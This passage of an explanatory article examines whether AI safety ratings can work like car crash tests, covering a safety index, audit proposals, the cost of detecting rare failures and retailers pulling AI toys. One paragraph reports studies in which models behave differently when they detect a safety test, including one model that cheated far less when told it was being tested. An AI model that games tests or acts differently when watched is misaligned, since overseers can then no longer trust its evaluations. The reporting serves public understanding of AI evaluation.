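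There seems to be no public record of a buyer choosing an AI supplier because of the Index. xAI received its F in July, and the share of businesses in Ramp's data that were xAI customers roughly doubled between June and October. Most of those customers had probably never seen the grade.

The Future of Life Institute also hopes to put pressure on companies' reputations, which could work even if customers ignored the grades. There is little sign that it is working yet. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four got a lower grade, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. Differences in the indicators and the panel could explain some of the small changes in grades. But the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat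 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system may be eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

Other assessments are aimed more at specialists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria, so it measures what companies promise more than what their products do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to the attestations that cloud providers buy. Independent auditors would see confidential information and examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an internal test. They define four levels of assurance but say the best current practice reaches only the first and the top two are not yet feasible. They want governments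 to make audits a condition of buying AI, which would give AI companies a commercial reason to pass them.

### What an AI crash test would have to measure

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has compared the company's reports on its models' flaws to a carmaker publishing crash-test studies, according to WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. But the crash-test ratings that car buyers rely on come from outside organizations, while Anthropic reports on its own products.

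The closest outside equivalent is the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media for families, launched in May and modeled on crash-test ratings. Its testers imitate how young people use AI, including in long conversations, and it publishes simple verdicts, such as an "Unacceptable Risk" rating for the AI features in Google Search. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund it but have no say in its results. IIHS's funding is more reassuring, because the insurers that provide it lose money when cars crash.

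An equivalent of the crash test for AI would need to give models realistic tasks, count serious harm and show that models with better scores cause less harm in use. Nobody seems to have shown this for a general rating of AI models. Designing such a test is harder for AI because people use the same model to write emails, advise teenagers and operate software. A model could be safe for one use and dangerous for another, so a single grade might mislead. Separate grades would be more accurate, but car buyers largely ignored separate grades and followed the overall award.

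Rare failures also take many tests to detect. If a model causes serious harm once in 100,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 ordinary tasks has a 99% chance of seeing none. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure. If each task cost $1, that would come to about $300,000 for each version of each model. Testers can find weaknesses sooner by trying to provoke failures, but the results don't show how often failures happen in normal use.

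The results would also go out of date quickly. A car's structure usually stays the same until the next redesign, but Duffy notes that AI models often gain new abilities weekly or monthly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit could become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend automatic monitoring between full reviews. Repeating the 300,000 tasks every month for ten products would cost $36 million a year, nearly twice the Youth AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $20 million.

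The parts of a car that carmakers strengthened for IIHS tests were just as strong on the road, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small and tentative experiment that found the opposite bias in an Anthropic model. The model cheated on 34% of attempts at a task, but on only 7% when the instructions mentioned a test of its behavior. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports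 that Chinese models increasingly recognize tests too. A safety rating could therefore make one model look more dangerous than it is and another look safer than it is.

### When a retailer acts on the tests

Published tests can affect sales even if shoppers never read them. In late 2026 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported that some AI toys had given its testers sexually explicit information or dangerous advice. More than 150 organizations and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's chatbot toys. According to Giella, Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands and said sellers of AI toys needed its approval in advance. Walmart says it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements. A large retailer can check a product for millions of parents, much as Delta judged Korean Air's safety better than passengers could.

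Amazon's response did not reward the safest toys, at least at first. It removed Miko's toys, although PIRG's researchers had noted improvements in one of them and Miko says the report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. Miko may win approval to return, but California and New York have passed temporary bans on certain AI chatbot toys, effective in early 2027. A toymaker whose products are banned will lose sales in both states, however well those products do in tests.
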